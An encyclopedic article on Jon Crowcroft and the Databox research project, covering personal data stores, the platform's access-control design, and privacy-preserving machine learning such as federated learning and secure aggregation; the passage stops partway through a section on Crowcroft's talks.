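# Jon Crowcroft and the Databox project on personal data stores

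## The argument for taking computation to personal data (2010 to 2016)

The Databox was a British research project to build a device that stores or accesses a household's data and runs other people's programs on it, under the household's control. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, paid for the project from 2016 to 2020, but the idea is some years older. Ordinarily, a phone, website or electricity meter sends what it records to a company, which processes the data on its own computers. Under the Databox scheme, the company would instead send a program to the data and receive only the program's result.

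Jon Crowcroft, professor of communications systems at Cambridge, made his name in computer networks. He worked on linking networks by satellite in the 1980s, and later on standards for carrying voice and video over the internet. He also led two Cambridge projects on "privacy by design". In Cambridge Network's *Privacy by design*, he explained that this means engineers build privacy into a technology from the start, whereas they usually add it later to satisfy the law.

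Crowcroft's role in the Databox was as a co-author of the 2015 paper that proposed it and of several papers that led up to it. Hamed Haddadi, then at Queen Mary University of London, led the funded project, whose own pages do not list Crowcroft. In *Valorising the IoT Databox*, Perera, Wakenshaw and colleagues (2016), including Crowcroft, credit the EPSRC Databox grant with supporting Haddadi, Richard Mortier and Derek McAuley. Crowcroft's support came from a European networking project and from the Hub-of-All-Things (HAT), a related British project that gave individuals data accounts and studied markets for personal data. In his slides for a talk that December, the Alan Turing Institute's *Privacy&Security in Data Science & Cloud* (2016), he listed "databox/hat" among his small pet project ideas.

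### One meter, 86,400 readings

The cloud consists of large remote data centres from which companies rent out or offer computing and storage. The edge consists of computers at or near the place where data arises, such as a phone or a home hub. A personal data store is any system that lets people hold data about themselves, or control access to it, in one place. It can run in the cloud or at the edge.

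An electricity meter that records a home's power draw in watts once a second produces 86,400 readings a day. Their sum, divided by 3.6 million (the number of watt-seconds in a kilowatt-hour), is the day's consumption. For a home that averages 400 watts, that is 9.6 kilowatt-hours. A supplier that charges a flat rate needs only this figure to write the bill. If the price changes through the day, a program in the home can multiply each reading by the price at that moment, add up the results, and send the supplier a single amount to charge.

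The readings themselves reveal far more. McAuley, a computer scientist at Nottingham, told Horizon, the university's digital economy research institute, that people might happily let a company know how many cups of tea they drink. But a second-by-second energy profile would let others work out when the house is empty. Sending only a total reduces that risk, but a week of very low totals still suggests a holiday. Taking readings less often isn't necessarily safe either. Perera and colleagues imagine one algorithm that needs a reading every three seconds to tell whether anyone is home, and a better one that needs a reading only every three minutes.

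McAuley (2011), in *Keeping it personal*, a set of conference slides, had already written down the two sums that matter here. With p<sub>i</sub>(t) for the power that household i draws at time t:

- bill<sub>i</sub> = ∫ p<sub>i</sub>(t) dt, one household's power added up over time;
- φ(t) = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(t), all households' power added up at one moment.

A home hub can work out the first alone. Calculating the second, the load on the network, requires figures from every home at every moment, so the homes have to combine their figures before any outsider sees them. Much of the later research concerns some version of this harder problem. Practice at the time fell well short of either. McAuley's slides include the traffic from one device on New Year's Eve 2010, which used 287 unencrypted packets to send ten characters giving a temperature and a wattage.

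### Forerunners, 2010 to 2014

The Databox grew out of the "personal container", which Mortier, Crowcroft, McAuley and others described in a 2010 paper. It was a virtual entity through which people would manage the digital traces they leave. Anil Madhavapeddy, a co-author of that paper, was building one that spring. In *Yurts for Digital Nomads* (2010), he reported that Google's free hosting service worked well for small records such as location traces but badly for gigabytes of photographs or decades of email. He concluded that no single place suited all of a person's data. *Unclouded Vision* (2011), by Crowcroft, Madhavapeddy and colleagues, named the decentralised opposite of the cloud "the Mist" and treated the two as ends of a spectrum, each with its own drawbacks.

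In *The Dataware Manifesto* (2011), which Crowcroft did not co-write, McAuley, Mortier and Goulding asked who should control the processing of personal data, wherever it is stored. They rejected the idea of making every company hand over all the data it collects and keep none, because customers would have to store the data and the company would lose much of its reason for collecting it. They also did not want all the data kept in the home, where somebody would have to maintain it and back it up.

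In the design by McAuley and colleagues, each person has a catalogue of the places that hold their data. A company that wants to query the data submits a program to the catalogue, along with the source it should run on, a schedule and a destination for the result. If the person agrees, the catalogue signs that exact program with a secret it shares with the source. The source checks the signature, runs the program and logs what the program read. If the company alters the code afterwards, the signature no longer matches. One example is a card company that sees a purchase in Tokyo and asks, "Is Derek in Tokyo?" The company learns nothing new if he is there, and if he isn't, it detects a fraud without learning where he is. At the time of writing, McAuley and colleagues had a prototype catalogue and a connector to Facebook. The scheme's weakness is that programs often run on the source's own machines,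 so people must trust the bank or the social network to honour the agreement.

*Privacy Analytics*, a 2012 paper by Crowcroft, Haddadi, Mortier and four others, proposed a system for answering questions about whole populations. The system would check a query's code, send it to participants' devices, combine the answers within groups of users and then across groups, and return a blurred statistic. It could blur the statistic by reporting a histogram with few bins, adding noise, including each person only with some probability, or coarsening locations until enough people shared one. All of these methods give up accuracy for privacy, and the authors admitted that a dataset can be distorted until it is useless. They were also open about their commercial aim. They argued that users, advertisers and retailers would gain, and that Google and Facebook might lose revenue, because a near-monopoly in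 targeted advertising would become a competitive market.

The same circle then gave the wider programme a name. Haddadi, Mortier and colleagues (2013), in *Human-data interaction*, complained that technical work so far had treated the edges of the internet as sensors and the data centres as the mine, and they proposed to put the person at the centre of the flow. Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, with Crowcroft again a co-author, set out three principles:

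- **Legibility** means that people can understand the data about them and the algorithms that process it. Publishing the code is not enough if nobody can follow it, and companies often regard the code as a trade secret anyway.
- **Agency** is the capacity to act: to opt in or out, and to correct both the data and the inferences that others draw from it. Mortier and colleagues did not expect everyone to exercise it all the time.
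- **Negotiability** covers what changes afterwards, as people's attitudes shift, social norms form and different legal systems apply.

### The 2015 proposal

Chaudhry, Crowcroft and four co-authors circulated "Personal Data: Thinking Inside the Box" in January 2015. The version published that October in the proceedings of a conference in Aarhus added McAuley as a seventh author.

In the January version of *Personal Data*, Haddadi, Howard and colleagues (2015) begin with the existing remedies. They thought the law moves too slowly for this market. Self-regulation had produced Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to track the user. A 2012 study found that two advertising agencies, out of thousands, had agreed to respect it, and the number had since risen to 20. Their explanation was that rules that ignore advertisers' interests are likely to fail, because advertising pays for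 the free services. Start-ups had meanwhile begun to offer personal data stores that let users charge for access. Most of these ran in the cloud, which left a single point of control. Users had to trust the start-up, its hosting company and the police of whatever country the servers were in, and had to hope that the cloud services did not combine the data they held. McAuley later sharpened this objection, telling Horizon that encrypting and guarding data in the cloud provides confidentiality but not privacy, because the person still cannot see who looks at the data or what they do with it.

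Haddadi and colleagues therefore proposed a personal platform that includes at least one physical device, such as a home hub. They set four requirements for it.

The Databox must be a trusted platform. Its proponents acknowledged that a box that gathers everything would know more about its owner than Amazon, Spotify or Google does. It therefore has to stay available, let the owner step in when an automatic rule goes wrong, and log all its actions so that the owner or an outside auditor can check them.

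The box must control access by letting its owner decide in detail what each outside party may ask. The authors mention two techniques that might help, differential privacy (adding calibrated noise so that an answer reveals little about any one person) and homomorphic encryption (computing on data while it stays encrypted). The case for local computation is strongest here, because permission has to be revocable. An owner can withdraw permission by stopping a company's program on the box, provided no copy of the data has left. Once the company has a copy, the owner can only ask it to delete the copy and hope that it does. Results already sent out cannot be recalled in either case, so the advantage of local computation depends on results being much smaller than the data behind them, as with the meter's daily total.

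The third requirement, data management, is that owners can inspect, edit and delete what the box holds, and can have it discard outdated data.

The last is incentives, which the proposal badly needs. An advertiser that ignores a browser's request has no obvious reason to send its programs to a box in someone's home. The authors proposed that the box handle money as well as data, so that people who refuse access can pay for the service with money instead. They also expected some companies to welcome the change. A firm that queries health records without holding them reduces its legal risk, much as an online shop avoids the rules on card security by leaving payment to PayPal.

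One of the authors tried to assemble the data that such a box would hold. The incomplete collection exceeded 55 GB and went back more than ten years. It included email, messages from more than six services, bank and mortgage papers, children's health records, sleep tracking and the remains of an account on Orkut, a defunct social network. No single step was difficult, but formats and logins differed between sources, and the authors called the work "infinitely fiddly". Not every phone and tablet could hold a full copy, so the authors suggested keeping the complete index on one or two trusted devices and letting the others send limited queries.

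### The barriers the authors conceded

Several groups had tried to build such systems before, but Haddadi and colleagues wrote that none had really succeeded, partly because of engineering problems. A home device must be reachable from anywhere, but firewalls and similar equipment block connections into the home, so earlier projects had fallen back on the cloud. Owners must also trust that the software does what its developers say it does, and that a series of seemingly harmless queries will not reveal too much when combined. Haddadi and colleagues thought open source code and sandboxing (confining a program so that it can touch only what its owner allows) were most likely to help.

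Other obstacles concern people, whose privacy preferences depend on the situation and are hard to write down for a machine. The paper cites a German study in which those who disclosed most on social media also said they wanted the most privacy, but kept disclosing for fear of being left out. The large platforms were better at making their services easy to use. Nobody knew whether users would pay for services they were used to getting free, or who would pay to run the box.

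Much personal data also concerns several people. A household's energy readings describe everyone who lives there. Someone who avoids Gmail still writes to people who use it, and one analysis that the authors cite found that 51% of the emails its author had replied to came from Google. Giving a box one owner does not settle who may give permission to use such data, and neither would better engineering.

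The authors' most damaging concession may be that too few people will want such a device if they see no need for it until a data breach hurts them. The authors also allowed that governments might act first and regulate data services as they do supermarket food, which shoppers assume is safe without signing a consent form. That fits awkwardly with their opening complaint that the law is slow. They named wide adoption as the test of success and called for trials with real households.

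### Crowcroft's own case

Crowcroft made the argument himself in *I always feel like somebody's watching me*, a University of Cambridge feature about his work with Mortier. His main complaint was about the power of companies and governments, which collect data through systems that people cannot see and give them no recourse. He did not object to large-scale analysis itself. Health data helps to track pandemics and improve treatment, and he thought most people were "actually okay" with sites that gather information to target advertisements. He wanted data owners to decide case by case. A patient might share records with a family doctor, who would then need the patient's authorisation before passing them to a drug company.

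He also argued that network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable as more people join, give each of a handful of cloud providers something close to a monopoly over one type of data. Neither he nor Mortier expected to persuade everyone to leave the cloud, but he said a decentralised system would help to keep the large providers honest if it became a reasonably common alternative. This is a much easier goal than replacing them, though it still requires enough users for the providers to notice.

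His evidence that those users exist was thin. He said that the vast majority of people value their privacy highly, and pointed to restaurant customers who objected to Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles that could record them at lunch. Objecting to a stranger's camera is free and takes little effort, so it doesn't show that people would buy and look after a box at home. The 2015 paper had been more cautious on this point.

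### The economic case

Perera's 2016 paper, with Crowcroft as the last of its ten authors, proposed creating the missing demand by making data worth money to its owner. "Valorising" in the paper means getting any kind of value from data, including money. In the proposed market, a Databox advertises only what sorts of data it holds. A buyer makes an offer and the owner adjusts the terms. The buyer's app (a third party's program that runs on the box) then processes the data there and sends back what the two sides agreed. This appeals to both sides because owners can permit the *use* of more data than they would release. In one scenario, a woman called Jane gives an energy company her smart-plug readings and receives, instead of money, a timetable for running her washing machine more cheaply. The company can use readings from thousands of homes to plan its supply.

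In economic terms, loss of privacy is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the decision that causes it. Governments can regulate an externality, or a market can put a price on it, and the HAT project chose the market. The authors thought this market had stalled because firms had no reason to return data to consumers who had no systems to receive it, and consumers would not invest in a system until firms returned their data. They expected the European Union's new General Data Protection Regulation to get the market moving, because it gave people the right to obtain their data and move it elsewhere. Crowcroft also signed this paper, which relied on the law to supply the data, a year after he and his co-authors had called the law too slow.

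The sums involved were small. One study that the paper cites found that users valued their browsing history at about €7, and details such as age and address at about €25. Single sales would bring in pennies. Datacoup, a start-up that bought personal data, paid $8 a month, and the authors did not know whether its business would last. They also acknowledged practical obstacles. Research on a decentralised social network had found that it needed about six copies of everything to be as available as a cloud service. Cloud companies had little reason to hand over control of data that they wanted to analyse themselves. Home devices are also expensive to debug, and the authors wrote that a visit from an engineer would immediately wipe out the owner's profit.

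## How the Databox was built and controlled access to data (2016 to 2020)

In October 2016 the team began a three-year project to turn the proposal into working software. Haddadi, who later moved from Queen Mary to Imperial College London, led it with Mortier at Cambridge and Professors McAuley, Tom Rodden, Chris Greenhalgh and Andy Crabtree at Nottingham. The BBC, BT, Microsoft Research and the telecoms company Telefónica joined as industry partners. The EPSRC grant, EP/N028260, was £1.5 million according to Imperial College London's *EPSRC Databox Project* and £1.2 million according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards trusted data sharing*. A second round of funding extended the work to 31 May 2020, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Databox*.

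That December, *Personal data management with the Databox* (Mortier, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) presented the software architecture under development and the state of the prototype. Crowcroft was one of the paper's thirteen authors. The abstract defines the Databox as a collection of physical and cloud-hosted components through which a person can manage, log and audit other parties' access to their data. The name therefore covers more than the physical box, including, for instance, the app store, which runs on a web server.

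By March 2017 the team was ready for outside developers. Mortier announced a launch in Cambridge and invited readers of a mailing list run by the Xen Project (2017), which makes open-source software for running several systems on one machine. The Databox ran on small desktop computers, and the team was trying to get it working on the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. Other members of the team published most of the design details over the next three years.

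### From the meter to the result

Every program on the Databox, whether an app or part of the system itself, runs in a container, a software package isolated from the other programs on the same machine. (The "personal container" of 2010 was a different idea.) A component called the container manager starts, stops and updates all the containers.

An electricity meter, a phone and a social media account are each a *source*. A *driver*, which an outside developer can write, fetches the meter's readings and puts them in a *store*. *Route-based Authorization and Discovery for Personal Data*, a 2017 workshop paper, explains that all stores answer requests in the same way, although sources differ in their formats and logins. An *app* reads from the store and does its calculation. It can then display the result, switch a device on or off, or pass the result to the *export* component, which sends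 it out of the house.

Each data source has its own store. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018), in *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, compare this design to a honeycomb and a central server to a "honey pot". An intruder would have to break into the containers one at a time, and the data inside is encrypted. The design gives less protection against someone who takes over the computer that runs all the containers.

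The stores also had to run fast enough on cheap hardware. In the first version, programs requested data through HTTP, the web's standard protocol. HTTP worked poorly with sensors that send readings many times a second, and it used too much memory for a Raspberry Pi. The team replaced it with its own protocol, Zest. In *On the Edge of Human-Data Interaction with the Databox*, a December 2019 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, Mortier reported that Zest needed about half as much memory and processing power as HTTP.

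### How a manifest becomes an agreement

An app comes with a manifest, in which its developer states who made it, what data it wants and which outside computers it needs to contact. One sample in the slides for the 2017 workshop talk lists a Twitter account as required and asks for GPS location without requiring it. The householder sees a short description of the app's purpose, a fuller notice with the information that European law demands, and the complete legal terms. Installation then takes four steps:

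1. The householder chooses which of the optional sources the app may use. Where the device and the app allow it, they also choose how often the app collects data and how often it reports.
2. The Databox saves these choices with the manifest as a service level agreement, and translates the agreement into rules that software can apply.
3. A component called the arbiter records the permissions and issues the app with digital tokens for the stores it may read.
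4. The container manager gives the app a private network connection to those stores and starts it, along with a new store for the app's own results.

A store checks the token whenever the app requests data. The tokens are macaroons, a type that can carry conditions. For example, the team had in mind a time limit on a guest's control of the lights.

*Building accountability into the Internet of Things* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2018) explains how the Databox checks that an app does what its manifest says. The arbiter keeps an app out of any store that the agreement does not cover. The network component stops apps from contacting the outside world directly, so everything has to leave through the export component, which sends only what the manifest permits. Householders can preview a result before it is sent and can stop the app at any time.

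The box also logs every request to a store, every export and every command to a device. Urquhart and colleagues hoped these logs would help detect breaches, but did not know whether software could spot a breach or whether an expert would have to read the logs.

The software can enforce rules about the sources, timing and destinations of data, but not about what the data is used for. It cannot detect whether a company that receives a figure for billing also uses it for marketing. Urquhart and colleagues acknowledged that technology cannot make a developer describe an app in language that people understand.

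The team tried to handle data that concerns several people. Each member of a household can have an account, and the box can require everyone who shares a store to agree before anyone deletes it. Mortier also suggested using physical objects as keys. A couple might allow access to their meter data only while a green tag sits in both partners' Databoxes, or while it sits in one and both people are at home. These measures give the second person a veto only if they have an account or a tag, and a visitor or a small child has neither.

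### What Henry's bank finds out

Mortier's talk included a cartoon about a man called Henry, who installs his bank's app on his Databox. Later, somebody in Thailand makes a large payment with Henry's card. The app looks up his location on the box and sends the bank the answer "no", meaning he is not in Thailand. The bank refuses the payment.

The bank already knew about the payment and where it came from, and it now learns that Henry was not in Thailand at the time. It does not learn which country he was in or receive the location records that the app consulted. Without the Databox, a bank making the same check would need a feed of its customer's movements, which would also reveal where he sleeps, works and sees a doctor.

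This is nearly the question about Derek and Tokyo from 2011, but Henry's program runs on a machine he controls, not on the computers of whichever company holds the location data.

However, the answer can be wrong if the data is out of date. The box has only the locations that Henry's phone has reported. If he flies to Thailand and the phone's battery dies, the app may rely on an old reading, and the bank may turn down a genuine payment.

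### What can still get out

A single "no" about Thailand reveals very little, but if the agreement let the bank ask about any area as often as it liked, each answer could halve the area left to search. Twenty answers would then be enough to pick out one place among a million. A limit on how often the app reports would slow this down, but the householder has to realise that a limit is needed.

Some results reveal a lot on their own. *Containing Personal Data Processing with the Databox*, an earlier set of slides by Mortier and Haddadi, describes a woman called Elsie who installs an app that compares health insurance. The app analyses data from her home and phone, her movements and her grocery shopping, finds that she has a healthy lifestyle, and gets her a big discount. The raw data can stay in the box, but an insurer that grants the discount still learns something about Elsie's health. It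 could draw the opposite conclusion about a customer who runs the same app and gets no discount.

Home insurance gives an even clearer case. Crabtree and colleagues describe an app that uses energy readings to estimate the probability that a house is occupied at each time of day. The app combines these estimates with location, alarm and door-sensor data into one score, then sends it to an insurer to produce a quote. McAuley had warned about inferring occupancy this way, but here an approved app does it deliberately. The export rules limit how much data leaves the house, but the amount of data is only a rough guide to how much it reveals.

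Crabtree and colleagues also recognised that a company with several apps on the same box could combine their results into a detailed profile. They suggested that another app could monitor for this and warn the householder about what the company might infer. Mortier's 2019 slides list several measures of privacy risk that such a warning could use, including k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. The team was still exploring these measures, so the published design left the householder to deal with the risk.

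The apps also needed checking. The platform's code was open for anyone to inspect, but the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that third-party apps would not be. A dishonest developer could hide meter readings in the last digits of an innocent-looking score, and a householder who previewed the score would see nothing wrong. The Academy said the team planned to vet every app, which it called an intensive process. Crabtree and colleagues described a looser arrangement in which the store would accept unverified apps but give them a high risk rating, leaving much of the judgement to users, who are the least able to make it.

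### Does the box hold the data?

Descriptions of the Databox differ on whether it stores data. Horizon Digital Economy Research describes "literally a box in your own home" into which people transfer their data, and where it stays. The Royal Academy of Engineering says that the box mediates access to the data sources without holding data, and that the system disposes of the data and the app once the analysis is done. The Academy adds that the team was still discussing whether the box should archive data that nobody else was keeping.

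Urquhart and colleagues call the box both a storage device and a gateway, which fits the architecture best. Its stores can keep data, and Mortier and Haddadi say in their slides that the box holds it locally "as appropriate". How much it keeps is a matter of choice. Keeping years of meter readings would let apps answer more questions, but would also make the box more tempting to a thief.

The Databox can control what apps do with its copy of the data, but for many devices the more important copy is elsewhere. A thermostat, for example, may send its readings to the manufacturer's cloud first and let the householder download them afterwards. The manufacturer still has the original and can use it under its own terms, as Urquhart and colleagues acknowledged. This weakens the 2015 proposal's case for revocable permission, because a copy has left the owner's control before the Databox receives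 anything. Crabtree and colleagues could only hope that manufacturers would let their devices send data straight to the box.

### A toolkit for developers

The Databox also needed people to write apps for it. Lodge, Brown and Crabtree (2018), in *Enabling Trusted App Development @ The Edge*, describe a toolkit that runs in a web browser, so developers can start without owning a Databox. They rebuilt Node-RED, a visual programming tool from IBM in which people build a program by joining blocks with lines. In their version, the blocks represent data stores, processing steps and outputs. The toolkit tests the finished app on made-up data in its own container.

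Its most original feature tracks personal data through the diagram. Coloured labels on the lines show where the data includes identifiers such as internet addresses, sensitive facts such as health, or other personal details such as age and spending. If the developer disconnects a Twitter account, the labels further along change at once to show that no identifiers remain. The system also covers what someone could infer from the data, such as how a phone's owner walks (from its motion sensor) or whom they spend time with (from a list of nearby Bluetooth devices). The labels are only as complete as the description that comes with each block, and Lodge and colleagues expected developers to find the subtler inferences difficult.

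Because the toolkit knows which sources and outputs an app uses, it can fill in that part of the manifest automatically. The developer adds the purpose and the legal information. The toolkit also gives the app a risk rating, which customers see in the app store. Four things raise it most:

- sending data off the box;
- operating physical equipment, such as a garage door;
- using insecure hardware;
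- running unverified code.

Lodge and colleagues called much of their work on risk a "placeholder", meant to show how a toolkit could make developers think about risk.

The Databox researchers published no usability evaluation of their toolkit. It was still changing, and they argued that measuring it too early would lead them to polish the details before they knew whether they had the right design. Instead, they showed it at events over two years, reaching by their estimate about 200 developers at hackathons, 1,000 people at public events (mainly the Mozilla Festival), and 2,000 at a BT trade showcase. These figures count everyone who came across the toolkit, whether or not they built a working app with it.

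The comments they collected are more informative. Beginners struggled with JavaScript, the programming language they still needed for anything unusual. Experienced developers complained that the blocks hid too much. One developer said that "coming up with an idea of what to build is half the trouble", but visitors from industry readily thought of uses in insurance, banking and advertising. These businesses have an obvious interest in knowing more about their customers, so the visitors' enthusiasm does not show that householders would want the apps.

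### Accountability under the new law

The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to follow its rules on personal data and to be able to demonstrate that they do. Crabtree studied what this meant for household devices under a separate EPSRC fellowship, worth £1,137,416 according to Nottingham's page on the award. He and his colleagues argued that a privacy notice at the start was no longer enough, and that people needed working controls that let them see what a device was doing and change their minds. European data protection regulators had already recommended that devices process data locally.

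The Databox fits several of these demands well. Householders can withdraw consent by removing an app, and the manifest shows them who wants their data and why. The design is stricter than the law in one respect, because it allows data to be processed only with consent. The regulation also lets companies process data on other grounds, such as a contract or their own "legitimate interests".

Urquhart and colleagues wrote that the Databox cannot stop an app from exporting data if the householder has agreed, and that people must then rely on the company to respect their legal rights. They also noted that the legal right to take one's data elsewhere does not cover conclusions a company has drawn by statistical inference, which many Databox apps would produce. To discourage exports, the team gave a worse risk rating to apps that send data out without giving people online access to it, and an app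 store badge to apps that send none out.

Both accountability papers compare the design with the regulation, requirement by requirement. Neither reports a test of whether householders understood the manifests or used the controls, and the designers themselves judged how well the system complied. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their model "largely symbolic at this moment in time". They planned to measure how the system performed on cheap and more powerful hardware as the number of apps grew, and to put Databoxes in homes to see how people used them.

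## Machine learning without pooling the data (2017 to 2026)

A Databox holds data from only one household. That is enough for an app that totals the home's meter readings, but machine learning usually needs far more. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula gives good answers on example data, and models usually improve with more examples from more people.

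In slides for a conference on mental health technology, *NIHR Mindtech 2017 National Symposium*, McAuley (2017) contrasted the usual approach of gathering data in the cloud and then analysing it with "the way of small data", which is to analyse at the edge and then combine the results. He left open which algorithms can work this way, when more participants can make up for less accurate results from each, and whether methods that repeat a calculation many times, as machine learning does, remain stable.

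The difficulty depends on the task. Suppose an app uses electricity readings to detect when the kettle is on. If a company has already trained the model, the box only has to run it. If the model mistakes this household's kettle for a heater, the box can adjust the model using the household's own readings. But training the original model takes readings from many homes, so the boxes have to cooperate.

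### Running a trained model at home

Crowcroft worked on running models locally with Jianxin Zhao, Mortier and Liang Wang, all at Cambridge. In *User-centric Composable Services*, written in 2017, they argued that AI "should and will be often deployed directly on users' devices". In a revised version for a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning Based Data Analytics on Edge Devices*, they wrote more cautiously that many services "could be" deployed this way. The Databox grant helped fund the work.

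Zhao and colleagues described a cycle in which more data makes a better model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. They doubted that regulation would break it. They also thought better cloud security would not be enough, because people would still have to upload their voice recordings or photographs and wait for an answer. Other researchers were already shrinking models to fit on small devices, but Zhao and colleagues pointed out that most people lack the data and computing power to train a model, and few know how to install one.

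Their answer was Zoo, a system for building services out of ready-made models. For instance, a user can identify several objects in a photograph by connecting a model that divides the picture into regions with one that recognises what is in each region. The user lists the parts in a configuration file. Zoo downloads any that are missing, joins all the parts and installs the result on a home device, a cloud server or a mixture of the two. As a demonstration, the team used one command to install InceptionV3, a Google network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, on a Raspberry Pi 3.

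They then ran two speed tests. Zoo relies on Owl, a numerical library that Wang had written, so they compared Owl with two established platforms, TensorFlow and Caffe2. Owl was the fastest on all three networks they used, whose parameters took up between 240 KB and 500 MB. The 2017 version of the paper used a different small network, of about 10 MB, on which Owl was slightly slower than the other platforms.

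The other test compared Zoo with Google's online Vision service on batches of 5 to 25 animal pictures. Zoo took a steady 0.6 seconds per picture. Google's service was slower over the team's 34-megabit connection, and its times varied more.

For this comparison Zoo ran on a laptop, which is much faster than a Raspberry Pi. The team measured how long each service took but not its accuracy, and Google's service could also detect faces and read printed words. The result shows that an ordinary laptop of the time could classify pictures at a useful speed without sending them anywhere. It does not address the shortage of data in one household, because InceptionV3 had already been trained on a large public collection of images.

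The authors also limited their privacy claims. They worried mainly about companies that collect too much data and then lose or leak it. They acknowledged that hackers also attack personal devices, and that several users might collude to work out other people's data from a shared model.

Some models are too large for a home device, and some companies will not release theirs. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics* (2017), Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues, including Haddadi, proposed splitting a neural network in two. The device runs the early layers and sends their output to the cloud, which runs the rest. The team could mostly reconstruct the original photographs from that output, so they retrained the network to produce nearly the same output for all pictures with the same correct answer. With the split at a late layer, the network still classified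 faces as male or female with 93.5% accuracy, down from 94%. An attempt to identify which of 100 celebrities was in the picture succeeded only 2.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. A later split improves privacy but requires more computation on the device.

### Adapting a model to one person

Sandra Servia-Rodríguez, Wang, Zhao, Mortier and Haddadi studied whether a device could improve a model with its owner's data. Crowcroft was not an author. Haddadi explained in an October 2017 blog post, *Privacy-Preserving Analytics using Edge Computing*, that he and his colleagues took a model trained on data from a small group of people and retrained it locally on a single user's data.

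One task in *Privacy-Preserving Personal Model Training* (Haddadi, 2018) was to recognise what people were doing from the motion sensor in their phones. The data came from 35 people walking, jogging, going up and down stairs, sitting and standing. The team summarised every ten seconds of recording as 43 statistics, and each person contributed about 150 of these examples, or 25 minutes.

The neural network was tiny by later standards. It connected the 43 statistics to 128 units, and those units to six outputs, one for each activity. Each connection, unit and output had one parameter, for a total of (43 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 6 + 6) = 6,406. A Raspberry Pi 3 could train it. The other task was to find the topics in a large set of Wikipedia articles.

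Retraining made the model more accurate on both tasks. One person's data may therefore improve a model even when there is too little to build a good one from scratch. The motion test is the better evidence for a household device, since Wikipedia articles are not personal data. But someone had to label each stretch of movement as walking or sitting before the network could learn from it, and most householders would not do that for their own sensors. The method also needs a first group of people willing to share their data, so it reduces pooling but does not eliminate it.

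### Training one model across many homes

Federated learning tries to avoid pooling raw data altogether. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A server sends the current model to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device trains the model for a while on its own data.
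3. The devices send back their changed parameters, and the server averages them to make the next model.

Devices with more examples count for more in the average. If device k has n<sub>k</sub> examples and ends the round with parameters w<sub>k</sub>, and the participating devices have n examples in total, the new model is

w = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub> / n) w<sub>k</sub>

If three homes have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and training leaves one parameter at 2, 3 and 4 respectively, its new value is (100 × 2 + 300 × 3 + 600 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.5. A plain average would be 3. The weighting makes good use of the data, but it pulls the model towards the home with 600 examples, which may not be typical.

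McMahan and colleagues recognised that devices hold different amounts of data and that no one person's data represents the population. They also warned that averaging can fail badly. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters gave a worse network than either, but when both started from the same parameters and then trained on different examples, the average was better than either. This is why the server sends everyone the same model at the start of each round. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a version in which devices report after every training step. These experiments partly answer McAuley's question about stability by showing that repeated averaging can work in practice, although there is no general guarantee that it will.

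Their favourite applications had an advantage over the motion study because text needs no separate labelling. The next word that someone types shows whether the keyboard predicted it correctly, and home sensors seldom provide such a check.

### What an update can reveal

The server never receives the readings, but the model updates it receives depend on them. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model with a separate parameter for each word in a dictionary. If the phone adjusts only the parameters for words its owner has typed, anyone who sees which parameters changed can list those words.

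Most neural networks mix their inputs more thoroughly, which makes the data harder for an attacker to recover. One common attack starts with a random guess at the data, calculates the update it would produce, and keeps changing the guess until its update matches the real one. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have since extended these attacks to language models, which could expose private text.

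Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested the guess-and-adjust attack on image recognition and found it unlikely to work against modern networks in realistic conditions, even when an update came from a single picture. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reported a much more successful attack, which calculates the pictures directly. An observer who did not interfere with the training recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128.

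The results are compatible because the methods differ, and the 2025 study does not show protection against an attack it did not test. However, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked a version of federated learning in which each device reports after one training step. McMahan's averaging method normally takes many steps before reporting, so the attack's success rate may not apply to it. A household should still treat an update as personal data.

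### Masks and noise

Secure aggregation hides each home's update by letting the server see only the total. In the example above, the weighted contributions are 200, 900 and 2,400. Each pair of homes agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If the first and second homes share the number 700, the second and third share 400, and the first and third share 150, then they send:

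- 200 + 700 + 150 = 1,050;
- 900 − 700 + 400 = 600;
- 2,400 − 400 − 150 = 1,850.

These add up to 3,500, and dividing by 1,000 examples gives 3.5 as before. A real system uses much larger random numbers, so a masked contribution by itself gives the server no information.

The total is exact, but the homes must exchange keys and coordinate. If one disconnects halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, and the system needs a way to recover. The total can also reveal individual contributions. With only two homes, each can subtract its own contribution to find the other's.

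Differential privacy deals with this problem by adding noise, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) rates secure aggregation as having a low effect on a model's performance and a medium operating cost, and rates differential privacy as medium to high on both. A system may need both methods, since secure aggregation hides the separate updates and differential privacy protects the result.

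### Crowcroft's two routes

Crowcroft discussed these choices in two talks. In his undated slides *Future Safe Havens*, he judged a hierarchy the easiest way to learn across many boxes. Intermediate servers, or aggregators, would pass along the "model learned so far". Each aggregator would need the trust of only some participants, who could switch to another. He saw a peer-to-peer network as an extension of this, with faster and more flexible switching.

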